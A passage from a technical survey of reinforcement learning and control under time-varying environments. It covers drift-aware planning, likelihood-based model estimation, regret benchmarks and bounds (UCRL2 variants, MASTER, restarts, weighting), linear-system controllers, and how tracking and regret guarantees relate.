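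If the tree has to stop early, the planner needs an estimate of the value beyond that depth. Using zero as the estimate at depth 6 can cause an error of up to 5.3 when α = 0.9 and values can't exceed 10. Lecarpentier and Rachelson suggest using the value of some policy in the snapshot and subtracting (L_r + L_p)·i/(1−α) to account for drift.

This deduction can be too small. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the probability of moving from it to a permanent state with no reward rises from 0 to 0.01. The first state's value drops from 10 to 9.17, but if the two states are at distance 1, the deduction is only 0.1. Csáji and Monostori's sensitivity bound, which contains 1/(1−α)², allows for a drop of 1.8.

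### Estimating the likeliest model

RATS needs a correct snapshot, which a learner in an unknown environment doesn't have. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ornik and Topcu, 2019) shows how to estimate one when no transition probability can change by more than a known amount ε per step. The method finds the sequence of models within this limit that makes everything observed so far most likely.

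In the simplest case, a dispatcher observes two trucks on the same route. The first is on time and the second is late. The probability of lateness can change by at most ε = 0.2 between them, so if it is q for the first truck, it is at most q + 0.2 for the second. The most likely model maximises (1−q)(q+0.2), which gives probabilities of 0.4 for the first truck and 0.6 for the second. With ε = 0, both estimates would be 0.5, the observed frequency of lateness. Without any limit on the change, they would be 0 and 1, and past observations would not help predict future lateness.

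The advantage over the plain frequency grows with a longer record. If 50 trucks are on time and the next 50 are late, a limit of 0.01 per truck gives an estimated probability of lateness that rises steadily from 0.005 to 0.995, while the plain frequency is still 0.5. If the dispatcher sets the limit ten times too low, at 0.001, the latest estimate is only 0.55. The method has no window length or forgetting factor to choose, but the limit on change plays a similar role.

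Ornik and Topcu also use the limit to decide what to explore. If ε is 0.01 and the learner knew a probability exactly 20 steps ago, that probability may have moved by up to 0.2 in either direction since. They measure this uncertainty for every state and action, and add it as a bonus to the value of actions that would reduce it. An action therefore becomes more attractive the longer the learner goes without trying it.

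They tested the method on a patrol whose environment changed once, a two-state process and a bandit that changed periodically, and estimating wind from a balloon's path. They report that it had smaller estimation errors and completed tasks faster than earlier methods.

For each state and action, finding the most likely sequence is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. But the problem has an unknown for every pair of states at every past step. With ten states, there are 100,000 unknowns per action after 1,000 steps. A system that runs indefinitely would have to drop or summarise old data.

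### Steering the parameters that can be adjusted

In some systems, the operator controls part of the drift. In *Time-Varying Parameters in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Srivastava and Salapaka (2022) consider drones that relay messages from moving users to a moving base station. The users and the base station follow known equations of motion. The operator chooses how the drones move and which route each message takes. Each hop incurs a penalty equal to the square of its length.

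The operator could recompute the best positions and routes at every instant. In the paper's simulation, this took about 10,000 times as much computing as the proposed method. The best positions also sometimes jumped farther within 0.1 time units than a drone could realistically fly, because the problem has many local optima.

Their method instead moves the drones continuously. It replaces the minimum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation, so that the total cost has a gradient F with respect to the drones' positions. Let c be the rate at which the known motion alone changes the cost. If the drones move with velocity u, the cost changes at the rate c + F·u. The method sets

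u = −[K₀ + (c + √(c² + ‖F‖⁴))/‖F‖²]·F,

where K₀ is a positive constant. The terms in c then cancel, and the cost changes at the rate −K₀‖F‖² − √(c² + ‖F‖⁴), which is negative whenever F is not zero. After each movement, the method updates the routes by solving the smoothed Bellman equation, or by a cheaper linear approximation.

Some known motions force the cost to rise, although Srivastava and Salapaka conclude that it never does and that the drones approach a local optimum. Suppose a single drone relays messages from a user to a fixed base, and the user is 2 units from the base. When the drone is halfway between them, the cost is 1² + 1² = 2. If the user moves until it is 3 units from the base, the lowest possible cost is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

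The proof covers only the case where F is not zero, so it misses what happens at a local optimum. There F is zero, so the formula sets u to zero and the cost rises at the rate c. As the system approaches that point, the required speed is about 2c/‖F‖, which grows without limit. The paper does prove that the speed stays bounded, but only by assuming that some well-behaved control can keep the cost from rising. In the example, the drone would have to move at half the user's speed to stay halfway.

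Although the method uses a forecast, it targets the frozen-time optimum. It uses the users' current speed but not their future positions.

### Recomputing the optimum after each change

A planner that knows the current model exactly still has to update its solution when the model changes. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, proved a lower bound on the computing time this takes. In their model, an update moves probability from one next state to another for a single state and action, and may also change the reward. With S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, the average time per update must be almost proportional to S·A·H in the worst case, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The bound applies even to rough estimates of the optimal value. They proved it for a fixed number of steps and state that it extends easily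 to an infinite horizon.

SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Under SETH, when each clause contains at most k variables, no algorithm remains much faster than trying all 2^n combinations as k grows.

The proof links updates to satisfiability through a problem about two lists of n sets each. If SETH holds, no algorithm can determine in much less than n² time whether a set in the first list contains a set in the second. Papadimitriou and Peng store the first list in the transition probabilities and load the sets of the second list one at a time through updates. The optimal value is high whenever a stored set contains the loaded one, so an algorithm with fast updates would solve the set problem faster than SETH allows.

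In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. SETH implies this hypothesis, so SETH is also false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is still correct, but it no longer rules anything out because its exception now applies.

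Updates may still be as slow as previously thought because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The new algorithm does not make updates faster, since the proof reduces satisfiability to updates, not updates to satisfiability. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect on satisfiability either.

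Finding another assumption to support the bound may be difficult. Bill Gasarch describes two similar setbacks in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Under one conjecture, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially n² time, and under the other, finding all shortest paths in a network takes essentially n³. Anthropic has found algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Gasarch suggests replacing the conjectures with weaker ones, such as an exponent of 1.5 for the first problem, but these would generally support weaker bounds.

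Papadimitriou and Peng also found, without assuming SETH, that a single update can require changing the action for almost every state in a written-out policy. For example, if the same two routes are available from 1,000 states, a small change in the cost of one route can reverse the best choice in all of them.

They also proved that handling a new action can take little computation. A new action can only raise the optimal value, so their algorithm passes a change in value on to other states only when it is large enough to matter. The average time per added action is roughly H⁵/ε³ for an accuracy of ε, regardless of the number of states. But for H = 50 and ε = 1, this is less than S·A·H only when there are more than about six million state-action pairs. The algorithm also does not handle existing actions getting worse, as they do with wear and congestion.

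Even if SETH had been true, the theorem would not have ruled out tracking slow drift with little computation, because its hardest cases use sudden changes that redirect an action from a state with a high reward to one with none. Under slow drift, a planner can keep its old values and apply the current Bellman operator once per time step, which takes one pass over the states and actions. The error stays bounded, as it does with a constant step size. If α = 0.9 and J* moves by at most 0.009 per step, the error settles at or below 0.081 on a scale of 10. Acting on these values loses at most 1.46 relative to the frozen-time optimum.

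## Regret-based methods for a fixed number of steps

A regret bound limits a learner's total loss over T steps relative to a benchmark, usually with T known in advance. Its usefulness depends on the benchmark, and the common benchmarks can differ greatly under drift.

### Static, dynamic and adaptive regret

Let ℓ_t(π) be the expected loss of policy π at step t, and let π_t be the policy the learner uses. Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy:

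static regret = Σ ℓ_t(π_t) − min over π of Σ ℓ_t(π).

This benchmark knows all T loss functions in advance but must keep the same policy throughout. Dynamic regret allows the benchmark to switch at every step:

dynamic regret = Σ [ℓ_t(π_t) − min over π of ℓ_t(π)].

Adaptive regret is the largest static regret over any interval of consecutive steps, so each interval can have a different fixed policy as its benchmark.

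Suppose the dispatcher sends out 1,000 trucks and roadworks begin after the first 500. The bridge delays 10% of trucks before the roadworks and 50% during them, while the tunnel delays 30% throughout. On average, 300 trucks are late if the dispatcher uses only the bridge or only the tunnel, and 200 are late if the dispatcher switches from the bridge to the tunnel when the roadworks begin. A dispatcher who always uses the tunnel has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 100. The adaptive regret is also 100, because the bridge would have made only 50 of the first 500 trucks late instead of 150. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) points out that the gap between the static and dynamic benchmarks can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T.

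In a Markov decision process, current actions affect later states, so the dynamic benchmark has two versions. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, add up the frozen-time optimal average reward of each step. Ortner, Gajane and Auer, in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use the highest expected total reward that any time-dependent policy could earn over the T steps, which requires knowing all future parameters. Cheung and colleagues prove that, if the total change is fixed, their benchmark falls short of this optimum by at most an amount proportional to √T, which is less than their bound on the regret.

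For linear systems, the benchmark may also be chosen with knowledge of the disturbances. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (Goel and Hassibi, 2020) compares its controller with the best sequence of inputs chosen in hindsight.

### Variation budgets

If the environment can change arbitrarily at every step, no learner can keep its dynamic regret low. Most bounds therefore assume a variation budget, an upper limit on the total change over the run. For a Markov decision process, the changes in rewards and transition probabilities are

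V_r = Σ_t max over x, u of |r_{t+1}(x, u) − r_t(x, u)|,

V_p = Σ_t max over x, u of Σ_y |p_{t+1}(y | x, u) − p_t(y | x, u)|.

V below stands for V_r + V_p, or for V_r alone in a bandit. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to nonlinear systems and limits the total change in the function that gives the next state.

Besbes and colleagues prove that in a bandit with K actions, the worst-case dynamic regret of any method is at least a constant times (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The exponents of V and T come from splitting the run into batches of n steps, in each of which one randomly chosen action earns ε more on average than the others. If ε is about 1/√n, the learner cannot reliably identify this action from n noisy observations, so it loses about εn = √n per batch, or T/√n in total. Changing the best action T/n times uses a budget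 of about εT/n = T/n^(3/2). A budget of V therefore allows batches of about (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which gives a total loss of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

### Restarts, windows and optimism

A learner can achieve this rate by discarding all its data every n steps. It then loses about √n per batch while it learns, plus at most about n times the change within the batch because some of its data are outdated. The total is roughly

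T/√n + nV,

and n = (T/V)^(2/3) makes the two terms equal. With a million steps and V = 1, the learner restarts every 10,000 steps, and each term is 10,000, or 1% of the highest possible total reward.

A sliding window drops the oldest observation each time a new one arrives, and weighting gradually reduces the influence of old observations, as a forgetting factor does. Wei and Srivastava (2021) show in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that restarts, windows and weighting all achieve the best possible rate in bandits with a variation budget.

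The learner also has to decide which actions to try. Many regret methods do this with optimism. They calculate a range of plausible rewards for each action and choose the action with the highest upper limit. If that action's rewards are low, the new observations narrow its range. With a window, the observations of an action the learner has stopped choosing eventually drop out, its range widens, and the learner tries it again. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, stresses that less noise lets the learner estimate rewards from fewer observations but doesn't remove the need to retry actions, because an action can improve while the learner isn't trying it.

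### A sliding window with widened confidence sets

The algorithm of Cheung and colleagues applies a window and optimism to a Markov decision process with S states and about A actions in each. Rewards average between 0 and 1, and the process runs on without being reset. The designer chooses a window length w and a widening parameter η. The algorithm divides the run into episodes and does the following in each one:

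1. For each state and action, it counts the n visits in the last w steps and calculates the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.
2. It treats a reward as plausible if it lies within 2√(2·log(SAT/δ)/n) of the average, where δ is a small failure probability.
3. It treats transition probabilities as plausible if the sum of their absolute differences from the observed frequencies is at most 2√(2S·log(SAT/δ)/n) + η.
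4. Among all plausible models, it finds the one with the highest achievable average reward, along with a nearly optimal policy for that model.
5. It follows this policy until the time is a multiple of w, or until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in the preceding window.

Without η, this would be a sliding-window version of UCRL2, the optimistic method that Jaksch and colleagues introduced in 2010 for fixed environments. Cheung and colleagues show how that version can fail, using an example with two states and two actions in each. In each state, one action moves the system to the other state and one keeps it in place, but the environment occasionally swaps the effects of the two actions.

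Suppose the learner starts in the first state with the action that stays. After the first swap, this action moves the system to the second state, where the learner's chosen action stays. At the second swap, the learner also changes its policy, so its new action in the second state stays as well. After the third swap, that action moves the system back to the first state, where the learner now uses the action it had not yet tried there, and this action also stays. If the window has 4,000 steps and the swaps are evenly spaced, both actions in both states almost always stay in the recorded data. According to the observed frequencies, reaching the other state takes about 1,001 steps on average, although at every moment one action would get there in a single step. Averaging over several easy environments can therefore make them look like a single, very difficult one.

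Regret bounds depend on the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the best policy for that trip. If a better state seems 1,000 steps away, being there can seem worth up to 1,000 more units of reward, which magnifies every error in the transition probabilities. Ordinary confidence sets do not solve the problem, because they shrink as data accumulate. Even the most optimistic model in such a set has a diameter that grows at least in proportion to √(w/log w).

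Widening the set by η gives the learner two possibilities. If the set contains the current transition probabilities, it contains a model whose diameter is at most D, the largest diameter of any frozen-time process in the run, and the errors stay under control. If it doesn't, the environment must have changed by more than η within the window, which a budget of V allows for at most about Vw/η steps. Leaving out D, S, A and logarithms, the main terms of the regret bound are

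Vw/η + ηT + T/√w.

The best η is √(Vw/T), which makes the first two terms each equal to √(VwT). Setting this equal to T/√w gives w = √(T/V) and a regret of order V^(1/4)·T^(3/4). With V = 1 and a million steps, the window is 1,000 steps long, η is 0.032, and each term is about 32,000.

The full bound is of order D·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·V^(1/4)·T^(3/4). For ten states, four actions and D = 10, the factors in D, S and A multiply the rate by 93. The bound then exceeds T, the most any learner could lose, until the run reaches about 74 million steps. Constants and logarithms raise this number.

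Widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, the same action has at least some minimum probability at every step of leading from the first state to the second. The two-state example lacks such an action because of the swaps. Cheung and colleagues show that inventory control meets this condition if every level of demand up to the shelf's capacity is always possible, because a shop can fill its shelf and some level of demand will then leave any given stock. Without widening (η = 0), the rate improves to (V+1)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

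### What the learner must know in advance

UCRL2 with restarts needs an upper limit L on the number of changes. Ortner and colleagues quote its regret bound as order L^(1/3)·T^(2/3). This bound is useful when there are a few jumps but useless for gradual drift, where L is close to T. Their own algorithm, Variation-aware UCRL, widens its confidence sets by the amount the environment changes in each phase, so that with high probability the sets contain every process that occurs in it. This improves the rate to V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), but the learner must know the variation in each phase, whereas the method of Cheung and colleagues needs only the totals for the run.

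When even the totals are unknown, Cheung and colleagues divide the run into blocks and use a bandit algorithm to choose w and η for each block, based on the rewards in earlier blocks. The regret of this method grows at a rate of (V+1)^(1/4)·T^(3/4).

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, which turns a suitable algorithm for nearly constant environments into one for changing environments. MASTER starts copies of the algorithm with different planned durations. In a block of 1,024 steps, for example, each stretch of 256 steps gets its own copy with probability 1/2, and each stretch of 16 steps with probability 1/8. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest planned duration acts while the others pause. MASTER can then detect large changes quickly from the short copies and smaller changes from the long ones.

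MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails. The first fails if a copy that has just finished earned much more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which suggests that some policy has improved. The second fails if rewards have fallen far below the optimistic estimates. For bandits and for tasks divided into episodes of fixed length, the regret is of order min{√(LT), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T}, which is the best possible rate even if L and V are known. In a process that is never reset, MASTER needs the maximum diameter, L or V as input to avoid an additional T^(3/4) term in its regret.

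This rate is not very informative for runs of ordinary length. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* shows that neither test can fail in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. In a run of a million steps with a failure probability of 1/T, the first test requires an excess of at least 31 to fail, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. The regret bound exceeds T for runs of up to 4 × 10^14 steps.

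Ortner and colleagues' bound has a similar problem. For ten states, four actions, D = 10, V = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, it stays above T until about 9 × 10^15 steps.

Knowing the budget can also matter more than MASTER's rate suggests. Suppose rewards have no noise and one action may improve once. If the learner knew that nothing would change, it could try each of the A actions once and stop exploring. To notice an improvement, it has to keep checking, and those checks are wasted if no improvement comes. Zhang proves that if one policy is used for all budgets, then for some budget its regret must be higher by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4) than that of the best method that knows the budget. With two actions and a million steps, this factor is about 27, up to a constant. In noisy problems, learning already adds about √T regret, so the learner can do some checking without raising the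 order of its regret.

### Restarts without a model, and weighted estimates

Variants of UCRL2 store a full model of the transitions. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) avoids this with RestartQ-UCB, an optimistic form of Q-learning for tasks divided into episodes of H steps. The algorithm resets all its value estimates on a schedule. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is (SAV)^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps, and V the total change in the rewards and transitions. This is H^(1/3) times the lower bound. A variant with two levels of restarts doesn't require V in advance.

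*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* keeps the basic algorithm but changes the restarts. A full restart sets every value estimate to its theoretical maximum, for example 20 at the start of a 20-step episode with rewards of up to 1. If the learned value is 3 and the variation budget allows the optimal value to have risen by at most 2, a partial restart sets the estimate to 5. The learner then wastes less time on actions that cannot be worth 20.

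Another version uses recent rewards to decide when to restart. Suppose the learner currently earns 60 per window of episodes, earned 40 in the window when it was first learning, and earned 100 in its best window. With n windows left, it compares the estimated reward from continuing, 60n, with the estimated reward from restarting, 40 + 100(n − 1), and restarts only if more than one and a half windows remain. The rule depends on the end date because a restart just before the end would leave too little time to make up the reward lost while relearning.

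In tests, the new restarts reduced dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB by 74% on random processes and by 91% on a problem designed to be hard to explore. The proven regret rate is still that of the original algorithm.

Weighting has been harder to analyse than restarts or windows. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, simplify the proof and extend it to linear mixture processes, in which an unknown parameter vector determines the transition probabilities. Their rate is V^(1/4)·T^(3/4), which matches earlier results for these processes obtained with other methods. In linear bandits, where expected reward is a linear function of an action's known features, three earlier papers claimed the better rate V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for windows, weighting and restarts. All three proofs had the same gap, and closing it raised the rate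 to V^(1/4)·T^(3/4).

The table compares the rates, leaving out logarithms and all factors except the amount of change and T. "Continuing" means the process is never reset.

| method | setting | required knowledge of the environment | rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with restarts | continuing | L | L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Variation-aware UCRL (Ortner and colleagues) | continuing | variation in each phase | V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
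| window with widening (Cheung and colleagues) | continuing | V_r and V_p | V^(1/4)·T^(3/4) |
| the same, tuned by a bandit | continuing | none | (V+1)^(1/4)·T^(3/4) |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | episodes | none | min{√(LT), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T} |
| MASTER | continuing | maximum diameter | min{√(LT), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T} |
| RestartQ-UCB | episodes | V | V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| weighting (Wang and colleagues) | episodes, linear mixture | V | V^(1/4)·T^(3/4) |

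### Linear systems with jumping parameters

The methods above assume bounded rewards, so a bad policy can lose at most 1 per step. In a linear system with quadratic costs, a bad gain can make the state grow exponentially. Regret bounds usually exclude this by assuming a stable system or a known stabilising controller.

Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain (2017), in *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling*, consider parameters that jump at unknown times. Each jump draws new matrices A and B from a known probability distribution. Regret is the expected sum of c_t − J(θ_t), where c_t is the cost at step t and J(θ_t) is the optimal average cost if the parameters stayed at their current values θ_t.

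The controller uses Thompson sampling instead of optimism. It draws a set of parameters at random from its posterior and applies the optimal gain for them. It draws again when the current episode outlasts the previous one, or when new data have reduced its uncertainty enough. To handle jumps, it also resets to its prior after phases of 1, 2^q, 3^q, … steps. If the expected number of jumps is at most T^α, with α below 1, the best q gives a regret of order T^((2+α)/3).

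The simulations used α = 0.2 and 50,000 steps, which gives eight jumps. With these values, the schedule restarts about 220 times, and the last phases have about 480 steps each. The average regret per step fell towards zero for both a scalar system and one with three state variables and three inputs.

The theorem assumes that every gain the controller might choose stabilises every system that might occur, so any permitted gain is a known stabilising controller. In the scalar example, the assumption holds if *a* stays between 1 and 1.6, but not if *a* can reach 1.7, because the gain for *a* = 1 does not stabilise that system.

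The proof uses the largest eigenvalue of the closed loop as a limit on how much the state can grow in one step. This can fail with several state variables. For example, the matrix M₁ from the discussion of unstable motion has only zero eigenvalues but doubles one component of the state. The proof then needs a stronger assumption, and a direct limit on growth in one step is enough.

### Linear systems that change gradually

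*Learning to Control under Time-Varying Environment* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses optimism for systems that run in episodes. At each step, the controller estimates A and B by least squares, using data since the last restart or from a sliding window. It searches a confidence set around the estimate for the model with the lowest optimal cost and applies that model's gain. The regret is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) with restarts every (T/V)^(2/3) steps, where V is now the total change in A and B. This result requires the restart interval to be at least as long as an episode. For shorter intervals, the paper's bounds are not sublinear in T.

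The theorem assumes that the system is stable without control and that A shrinks every state in a single step, which excludes even the scalar system with *a* = 1. It also limits the inputs and disturbances so that the state never exceeds 1.

The experiments of Han and colleagues go beyond these assumptions, so the theorem does not explain their encouraging results. In one system, each step adds half of the second state variable to the first, and without control the second never decays, so the first can grow without limit. Averaged over five runs, restarts did better when the system jumped, and the window did better when it changed slowly. Both methods used 20 steps of data. The comparison controller, with a fixed LQR design, became unstable.

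Adaptive regret suits systems where a fixed policy is a reasonable benchmark over short stretches but not over the whole run. *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2020) studies it for linear systems with changing matrices that the controller knows. An adversary may choose the disturbances and the convex costs. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) treats unknown matrices.

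For unknown systems with n state variables and m inputs, Han and colleagues report that the adaptive regret relative to linear feedback policies is of order

e^(Ω(nm))·T^(1 − 1/(2(nm+3))),

where Ω(nm) is at least proportional to nm. With six state variables and two inputs, as in the quadrotor example, the average regret per step falls only as T^(−1/30). Halving it takes a run about a billion times as long.

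### When drift continues at a constant rate

All these rates are sublinear only if the environment changes little in total. Suppose instead that the rewards in a bandit change by v at every step. They can do this for ever within a fixed range by moving back and forth. The budget is then V = vT, and the regret bound becomes

V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) = (vT)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) = v^(1/3)·T.

The average regret per step no longer falls as the run gets longer. The table shows this average, leaving out constants and logarithms.

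| steps T | total change V = 1 | constant drift v = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10^9 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

No algorithm can avoid this linear growth in the worst case, because the lower bound from Besbes and colleagues, which applies to every method, also grows linearly. A weaker upper bound such as V^(1/4)·T^(3/4) becomes linear too, with a larger average regret per step of v^(1/4), or 0.032 for the drift in the table. For the Thompson sampling controller, jumps at a constant rate correspond to α = 1, so its bound of T^((2+α)/3) becomes T.

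Constant drift doesn't always cause this much regret. The lower bound comes from a case where the best action changes unpredictably and its advantage is too small to detect in time. If one action stays clearly better than the rest while all the rewards drift, a learner can find it once and lose little afterwards. In the worst case, the best restart interval is v^(−2/3), or 10,000 steps for the drift in the table. This interval doesn't depend on the length of the run, so the same schedule can continue indefinitely.

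## What a tracking guarantee and a regret guarantee say about each other

A tracking guarantee limits the distance between a learner and its current target, while a regret guarantee limits the sum of the learner's losses over T steps. A learner can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

When the optimal gain in the scalar example drifts steadily, a controller that follows it with small updates has an excess cost of about 0.00036 per step, or 0.02% of the optimal cost. The excess stays at that level for as long as the drift continues, so the regret relative to the current optimum grows linearly and reaches about 360 after a million steps.

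Suppose another controller is optimal except for bursts of extra cost at steps 1, 4, 16, 64, …, where the burst at step 4^j adds 2^j. If the latest burst by step T came at step 4^J, the total extra cost is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^J = 2^(J+1) − 1, which is less than 2√T because 2^J is at most √T. The regret is therefore sublinear even though the bursts grow without limit.

| steps T | steady excess: total | bursts: total | bursts: average per step | largest burst |
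|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 360 | 1,023 | 0.001 | 512 |
| 10^9 | 360,000 | 32,767 | 0.00003 | 16,384 |

After about 23 million steps, the controller with bursts always has the lower total cost. But in the scalar system with *a* = 1, a cost of 16,384 in one step means a deviation of about 109, whereas the deviation is normally near 1 under noise of variance 1. For steering a ship, a steady excess cost would be preferable to such a large deviation.

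Neither guarantee therefore implies the other without further conditions. The table compares the main types of guarantee.

| guarantee | benchmark | time span | what may go wrong during learning | policy at a given step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracking error | current frozen-time target | no end | any loss that the starting error causes | close to the target once the starting error has faded |
| stability, as in Bartos and colleagues | none | no end | states up to a fixed limit | keeps the state bounded, but may be far from optimal |
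| dynamic regret | best policy for each step | T steps | any losses whose total stays within the bound | good at most steps if the bound is small compared with T |
| static regret | best single policy for the run | T steps | any losses whose total stays within the bound | may be poor for the current parameters |

### Converting one guarantee into the other

The conversion from tracking to regret is simple when each update removes a fixed fraction of the error. If e(t+1) ≤ ρ·e(t) + v(t), where v(t) is the target's movement at step t, then adding up the errors over the run gives

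Σe(t) ≤ (e(0) + V)/(1−ρ),

where V is the total movement. With ρ = 0.9 and a movement of 0.001 per step, V is 1,000 after a million steps, so the errors add up to about 10,000. If the loss is proportional to the error, the regret is sublinear whenever the total movement is. Under steady drift both grow linearly.

Conversely, a regret bound limits how often large losses occur. If a bandit method's dynamic regret is 10,000 after a million steps, its loss relative to the best action averages 0.01 per step. This loss is never negative, so it can exceed 0.1 in at most a tenth of the steps. The bound does not determine which steps these are, so they could all come at the end.

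Limiting individual losses requires two more conditions. Suppose the excess cost can fall by at most 0.01 per step, and its total over every window of 10,000 steps is at most 10. A peak of height h then takes at least 100h steps to subside and adds at least 50h² to the total, so h cannot exceed 0.45. The controller with bursts violates the first condition because its excess cost drops to zero in a single step.

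Some regret methods have a guarantee that holds on every window. For example, under steady drift, a bandit method that restarts at fixed intervals has the same regret guarantee in each period between restarts. This gives it a tracking guarantee that holds indefinitely, but only for the average loss over a period.

### Bad spells in methods with low regret

Real algorithms can have the same problem as the controller with bursts. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss per step in a bad spell is bounded, but the spells can get longer. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) reports this behavior in KLUCRL, an optimistic method related to UCRL2. In a single run, its periods of suboptimal play became longer and longer, even after the initial learning phase.

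The cause is the doubling trick, a rule under which the learner keeps its policy until it has doubled its number of uses of some action in some state, then computes a new one. If it has used a poor action 1,000 times, its next test of that action can last another 1,000 uses, and the test after that can last 2,000. The tests also become rarer, which keeps the total regret low.

Boone and Gaujal measure the expected loss in the T steps after such a test begins, for tests late in the run. They prove that for UCRL2, KLUCRL and similar methods, this loss grows in proportion to T, the worst possible rate. The theorem concerns fixed processes in which every policy keeps returning to every state and the learner can never stop exploring. They replace the doubling requirement with a required percentage increase in uses that shrinks over time. With this change, the loss after a test begins grows only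 logarithmically in two classes of processes, and the total regret stays about the same. So two methods with nearly equal regret can differ greatly in how long they use a bad policy.

When costs have no upper limit, sublinear regret also permits high peaks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller has sublinear regret almost surely. As a result, the average squared error in following a reference approaches the noise variance, the lowest value any controller can achieve, and the averages of the squared outputs and inputs stay bounded. But the paper guarantees only that the largest squared output and input grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Growth as T^0.9 would satisfy this guarantee and allow an output of about 500 after a million steps.

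### Counting the bad episodes

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the policy's loss exceeds a chosen ε. Unlike a regret bound, it does not allow such episodes to recur forever. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an algorithm designed for one ε can behave arbitrarily at other accuracy levels. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill note in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) that many such algorithms stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the optimum. In a drifting environment, such a learner would keep this policy after it became outdated.

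Their alternative, uniform-PAC, limits the number of episodes with a loss above ε for every ε at once, which also limits regret. Suppose that limit is 100/ε². If we sort the losses from largest to smallest, the k-th is at most 10/√k. The regret over K episodes is the sum of these losses, so it is at most 20√K, or 20,000 after a million episodes.

Even this does not guarantee a good policy in any particular episode. With ε = 0.5, the same limit allows 400 bad episodes, which can occur at any time. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection and argues for guarantees that also cover the policy in use in each round.

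These guarantees were developed for fixed environments. Under steady drift, a controller whose excess cost settles at 0.00036 cannot have a uniform-PAC guarantee, because its excess cost is above 0.0001 at every step. It can still have a PAC guarantee for the single level ε = 0.001, which closely resembles a tracking guarantee.

### Linear regret and stability

For a linear system with adversarial disturbances and a fixed feedback gain, even a linear regret bound implies stability, although linear growth counts as failure in most of the literature on regret.

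Let x(t+1) = m·x(t) + w(t) be the scalar closed loop, where m = *a* − k and an adversary chooses disturbances of size up to W. The benchmark is the best sequence of inputs chosen with all the disturbances known in advance. Its total cost grows at most linearly, because any stabilising gain achieves that. If m is 1 or more, the adversary can push in the same direction at every step, and if m is −1 or less, it can alternate direction. In both cases the state grows to at least W·t in size, so the squared states add up to at least about W²T³/3, which eventually exceeds any linear bound. A linear regret bound that holds for every sequence of disturbances therefore implies that m lies strictly between −1 and 1.

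Conversely, if the loop is stable, the state stays within W/(1−|m|) plus the effect of the starting state, so the cost per step is bounded and the regret is at most linear. With several state variables, the same argument applies to a direction that the closed loop does not shrink, provided the disturbances can act in every direction and the cost penalises every deviation.

This equivalence can fail when the gain changes over time. Suppose that m is zero except at the steps 4^j, where it is 2^j. At each of these steps, the loop magnifies the latest disturbance by 2^j, then erases it one step later. The resulting squared states and inputs are of order 4^j, so their sum up to step T is at most proportional to T and the regret is linear. The effect of the starting state also disappears, but the state itself can reach about W√T. Under drift the gain has to change, so a bound on the state needs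 its own proof. If the state and the gains are both bounded, linear regret follows.

### When bounded dynamic regret implies stability

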